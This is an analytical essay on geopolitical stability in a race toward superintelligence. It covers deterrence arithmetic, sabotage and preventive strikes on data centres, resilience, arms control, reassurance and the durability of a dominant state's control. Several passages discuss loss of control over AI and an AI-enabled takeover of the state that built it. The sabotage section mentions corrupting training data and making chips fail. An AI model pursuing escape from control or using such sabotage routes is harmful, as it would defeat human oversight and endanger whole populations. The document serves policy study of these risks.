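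Suppose a rival and the leading state dispute a prize that yields 100 a year. If the rival fights now, it loses 10 in the war, which settles the dispute for good and leaves it with 50 a year on average. If it waits, it gets at most the whole 100 this year, then about 10 a year once the leading state has its edge. Over two years, waiting is worth at most about 110 and fighting is worth 90, but over three years, waiting is worth at most about 120 and fighting is worth 140.

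The leading state could promise to leave its rival 50 a year forever, and both would do better than in a war. But once the leading state had the edge, it could take 90 a year, and the rival couldn't stop it. The rival knows this in advance, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

More generally, if the rival's later share is s a year, war costs it c, and it looks N years beyond the first, fighting is better when

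(50 − s)N > 50 + c.

| Case | Later share (s) | Cost of war (c) | Years beyond the first before fighting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Rival sees only a 25% chance of a decisive edge | 40 on average | 10 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons protect most of the rival's share | 45 | 10 | 12 |
| War would be catastrophic | 10 | 1,000 | about 26 |

A rival that expects to catch up again after one bad year should wait rather than start a war early, no matter how far into the future it plans, because it could gain 60 before it would lose 40, and it would take that loss only once. The danger of an early war therefore depends on both the size of the edge and how long the rival expects it to last.

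### Sabotage

A rival might be able to stop the leading state's AI project without a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to wreck its project before it is finished. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they feared that the state would control its superintelligence or lose control of it.

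A rival would start by spying. It might then pay insiders to corrupt the training data, or have hackers make the chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its developer expected. Training runs go wrong often enough that the developer might never suspect an attack. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and give rivals years to sabotage the construction.

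The paper argues that this standoff already exists but has to be maintained. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, and the paper recommends a similar understanding not to fortify data centres. It also recommends building them far from cities and letting inspectors in so that rivals can tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

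Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and assigns a probability to each, with the United States as the leading state and China as the saboteur. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that belief, he sees a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI by at least six months. Given both, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%. His figures also imply a 17% chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war.

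One objection is that AI has no clear line to defend. A nuclear strike is a single unmistakable event, but a laboratory's computing power grows a little every month, and the leading state could avoid giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that uncertainty can deter too. Russia is probably more careful because it does not know exactly which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft. China might also see no need for sabotage if it expected to keep catching up. Or it might not see the danger, since Delaney thinks many influential people there doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

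A six-month delay would wipe out most of the present American lead, so even modest sabotage could make a large difference. But the saboteur would have to keep doing it against a victim that was now looking for it and had a reason to retaliate.

### Preventive attack

American analysts have also considered the opposite case, in which the United States would have to stop China. An August 2026 CNAS report recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, considers sabotage and cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. The headline is stronger than the recommendation, which is only to study intervention.

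The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, likened talk of such attacks to terrorism and pointed out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Its hostility is unsurprising, but it shows a risk of planning in public, because a Chinese official who reads that Americans are studying strikes on Chinese data centres has more reason to prepare strikes on American ones.

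The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is mixed. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq set up a larger secret programme. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not rebuild it. In the example with the prize, a war settles the matter for good, which makes fighting look better than it would if the other side could start again. AI projects would probably recover more easily than reactors, because many people know how to build the models and copies can be kept anywhere.

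In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller of RAND examines how to prevent such attacks. He stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming first strike that was never possible. Mueller compares Japan in 1941, which went to war with the United States because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, with a China facing decisive defeat in an AI race.

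A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race from sabotaging the leader. If each side destroyed half of the other's data centres, the side with the better ones would lose more, so the trailing state might happily accept the exchange. Mueller compares this to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. A threat of wider punishment would be more frightening but harder to believe, and it would not deter a saboteur who expected to stay anonymous.

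Mueller points out that the leading state might be the one to attack, striking its rivals to preserve its advantage once it had AGI. By then it would have better hacking tools and perhaps better defences, while its rivals would still be months from catching up. He also says China might not want to attack at all. It could let the Americans do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to use them faster.

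### Riding it out

A rival may decide against an attack that it expects to fail. The *AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is based on this idea. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, and would develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The goal is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

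A lagging state following much the same policy would have spare data centres, several separate military networks, stockpiles of parts, and factories that could switch quickly to making countermeasures. Few of these measures threaten anyone else, but they cost money in peacetime, and an attacker can exploit any weak point the defender missed. Private companies may also resist paying for duplicate equipment they hope never to need.

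Rideout conflicts directly with mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that no state dares to seek a monopoly. If the leading state hardens its data centres, it gives rivals less temptation to attack but also takes away one of their means of stopping it. A nervous rival might strike before the hardening was finished. Mueller recognises the general problem that a state cannot both make itself as safe as possible and reassure others by staying vulnerable.

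Resilience is most useful if the edge turns out to be large but not decisive. A target that keeps half its networks running might hold out for the year or so it needs to catch up. Against a decisive edge, resilience would only delay defeat and add to the losses.

### More nuclear weapons, or more friends

Nuclear weapons give a lagging state time, and it can add to its arsenal without matching the leader's AI. Fearon's essay in the same volume by Kreps and colleagues lists ways to keep retaliation possible even against missile defences far better than today's. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state and hide them there, or leave weapons on the seabed. Its missile submarines could patrol Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where enemy anti-submarine forces cannot follow. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part out of concern about American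 missile defences.

Fearon agrees with Winter-Levy that disputes between nuclear powers favour the side willing to run more risk, and compares them to an auction rather than a wrestling match. If he is right that AI will not change this, a rival would keep a large share of what is in dispute and would have much less reason to attack early.

Efforts to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could be found, stolen or set off by accident, and its discovery might start the war it was meant to prevent. Putting missiles on higher alert might raise a state's yearly chance of starting a nuclear war by accident from, say, 0.1% to 0.5%, and its risk over 20 years from 2% to almost 10%. Fearon accepts that such efforts could be dangerous as well as expensive.

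Alliances would let weaker states pool chips, engineers and factories, and spread their laboratories over several countries. They might also bring protection from an ally's nuclear weapons. But the leading state can offer one member good terms to leave. Napoleon repeatedly broke up coalitions by making separate peace with Austria, Prussia or Russia, and Europe took more than 20 years of intermittent war to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France for good. A coalition facing an AI lead might have only months. Pooling would help its members build more, but it would not improve their best model unless they could also combine their research.

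### Agreeing not to race

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that states should agree not to race because racing defeats its own purpose. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that a state trying to win would have to overcome three dangers. Its rivals might go to war to stop it. It might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat a superpower's army. And whoever controlled the system might use it to take over the state that built it, which in the American case would end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

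Their conclusion depends partly on what each state expects the other to do. Suppose, for example, that winning the race is worth 20 to a state and that it has a 70% chance of getting past each of three dangers. Its overall chance is about 34%, so racing alone is worth about 7. Suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 10, a race between both states is worth 3, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

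If the state is 90% confident of avoiding each danger, racing alone is worth almost 15, and it should race whatever its rival does. A dictator who already holds absolute power may not mind the third danger. If he is 70% confident of avoiding each of the other two, racing alone is worth 9.8 to him, nearly as much as mutual restraint. The argument therefore works best for a cautious democracy and may not persuade an overconfident government or a dictator.

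An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that this will be feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in their essay for Kreps and colleagues. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors who got close enough to tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. Their view looks closer to the truth in 2026 because the most capable models are commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe would settle for rules that make military AI recognisable, enforced by a cartel of leading states and companies.

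Counting chips may be more promising. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, suggests accounting for how a country uses most of its computing power, so that only an acceptably small amount remains unexplained. But if a country had five million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95% of them, the other 250,000 could still support a very large secret project.

Shared dangers may lead rivals to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation on keeping the technology from spreading. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which is still far short of agreeing to inspections.

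### Can the leading state reassure its rivals?

The leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its edge to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States might do this and how hard it would be. A government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could resist it. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may change their minds as total victory comes within reach.

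Expensive gestures do not show rivals that a government is peaceful. A peaceful government might spend billions on reassurance to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive one would gain even more by avoiding an attack, so it would be at least as willing to pay. Public promises are also weak, because voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.

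A deposit that the leading state would forfeit if it broke its word is better in principle, because it changes what the state stands to gain. But the deposit would have to be enormous. In the prize example, breaking the promise brings the leading state an extra 40 a year, or 800 over 20 years, which is eight times the prize's whole annual yield.

The paper also considers building restraint into the AI itself. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. If every model reliably refused to help overthrow foreign governments, or to help build a successor that would, the promise to respect sovereignty would no longer depend on who was president. Nobody knows how to make a model refuse so reliably. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret model lacked the rule. Even a model that obeyed the rule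 could still invent something useful in a war.

Perfect reassurance may be unnecessary, however, because a rival will rarely be certain that it is in danger. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive edge is possible, a 50% chance that the leading state would then get one, and a 50% chance that the leading state would use it. The chance of all three is 12.5%, and in the example the rival would have to look 12 years ahead before fighting seemed better. If it halved its estimate of the chance that the leading state would use the edge, it would have to look 24 years ahead. Weak measures such as regular talks and public rules could therefore help, though only while the rival remains uncertain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise suggests combining mutual restraint and assurance with resilience rather than threatening preventive war.

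### Making dominance permanent

If rivals fail to stop the leading state, it may come to dominate them. Bostrom's *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) describes what lasting dominance would involve. A singleton, his term for a world order with one highest decision-maker, prevents threats to its own supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and who holds which territory. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and local governments could survive beneath it. Bostrom thought a singleton could end wars and arms races, but he warned that if it went bad, there would be nobody outside it to put things right.

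A leading state that wanted to become a singleton would have to find new AI projects, deny them chips, and destroy any that started anyway. Large projects are fairly easy to find because they need huge buildings and a lot of electricity. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. Satellites can spot a project with 100,000 chips, but one with 100 would fit in an ordinary office building.

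Control over chips would last longer, because chips wear out and few companies can make the best ones. If 15% of a country's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would lose half of them in a little over four years. Brundage describes export rules under which a supplier could switch chips off remotely if the buyer broke an agreement. He intends this to enforce safety standards, but a dominant state could also use it to make other states obey.

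Chip controls currently offer far less than a permanent lead. Anthropic, which would benefit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, claims that action against smuggling and distillation might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The United States also could not maintain the controls alone, because it depends on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. It would have to keep those partners loyal or replace them. And if a country cut off from foreign chips learned to make its own, the dominant state would have to monitor that country's chip factories as well as its laboratories.

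The remaining option is to strike anyone who rebuilds. Suppose there are five secret projects a year and the dominant state has a 99% chance of catching each one. Over 50 years, the chance that at least one of the 250 projects escaped would be about 92%. One escape might not end the state's dominance, since the hidden project would have to catch up with an AI that was probably improving too. But the dominant state would need to be ready for decades to bomb a data centre in any country, and it could not safely do that to a country that still had a working nuclear deterrent.

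### How such control could fail

Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over the periods that worry Clare and Caplan.

| Yearly chance that control fails | Chance it lasts 100 years | Chance it lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The dominant state's risk of losing power might fall with time, as its surveillance improved and rivals forgot how to build what it had banned. But the risk would have to fall a long way to reach 0.01% a year, a level no government has ever come close to.

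The dominant state could lose control of its own AI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, and that loss of control is most likely when it does. Rivalry makes officials more willing to take risks. In 1942, when physicists on the American bomb project wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton was prepared to accept a three-in-a-million chance. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of disaster.

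Winning would remove the pressure to hurry, so the dominant state could stop improving its AI, but a hidden project would then have a fixed target to catch up with. If the state kept improving its AI and each year's new system brought a 1% chance of losing control, the risk over a century would be about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower danger, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer manage without them. A state that relied on AI to watch the whole world would be especially exposed to this danger, because no human staff could take over the job.

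People inside the dominant state might also end its control. In a democracy, voters could tire of paying to police the world, or elect a government that thought it wrong. That would be less likely if the project had already destroyed the democracy, as Katzke and Futerman fear. A dictator would not have to face voters, but he would eventually die, and his generals might fight over who commanded the AI. He could try to prevent this by building AI that kept obeying his wishes after his death. Each generation of AI would then have to pass the same rules on to the next, which *Demonstrating Restraint* describes as extremely difficult even when the rule is as simple as respecting other countries' borders.
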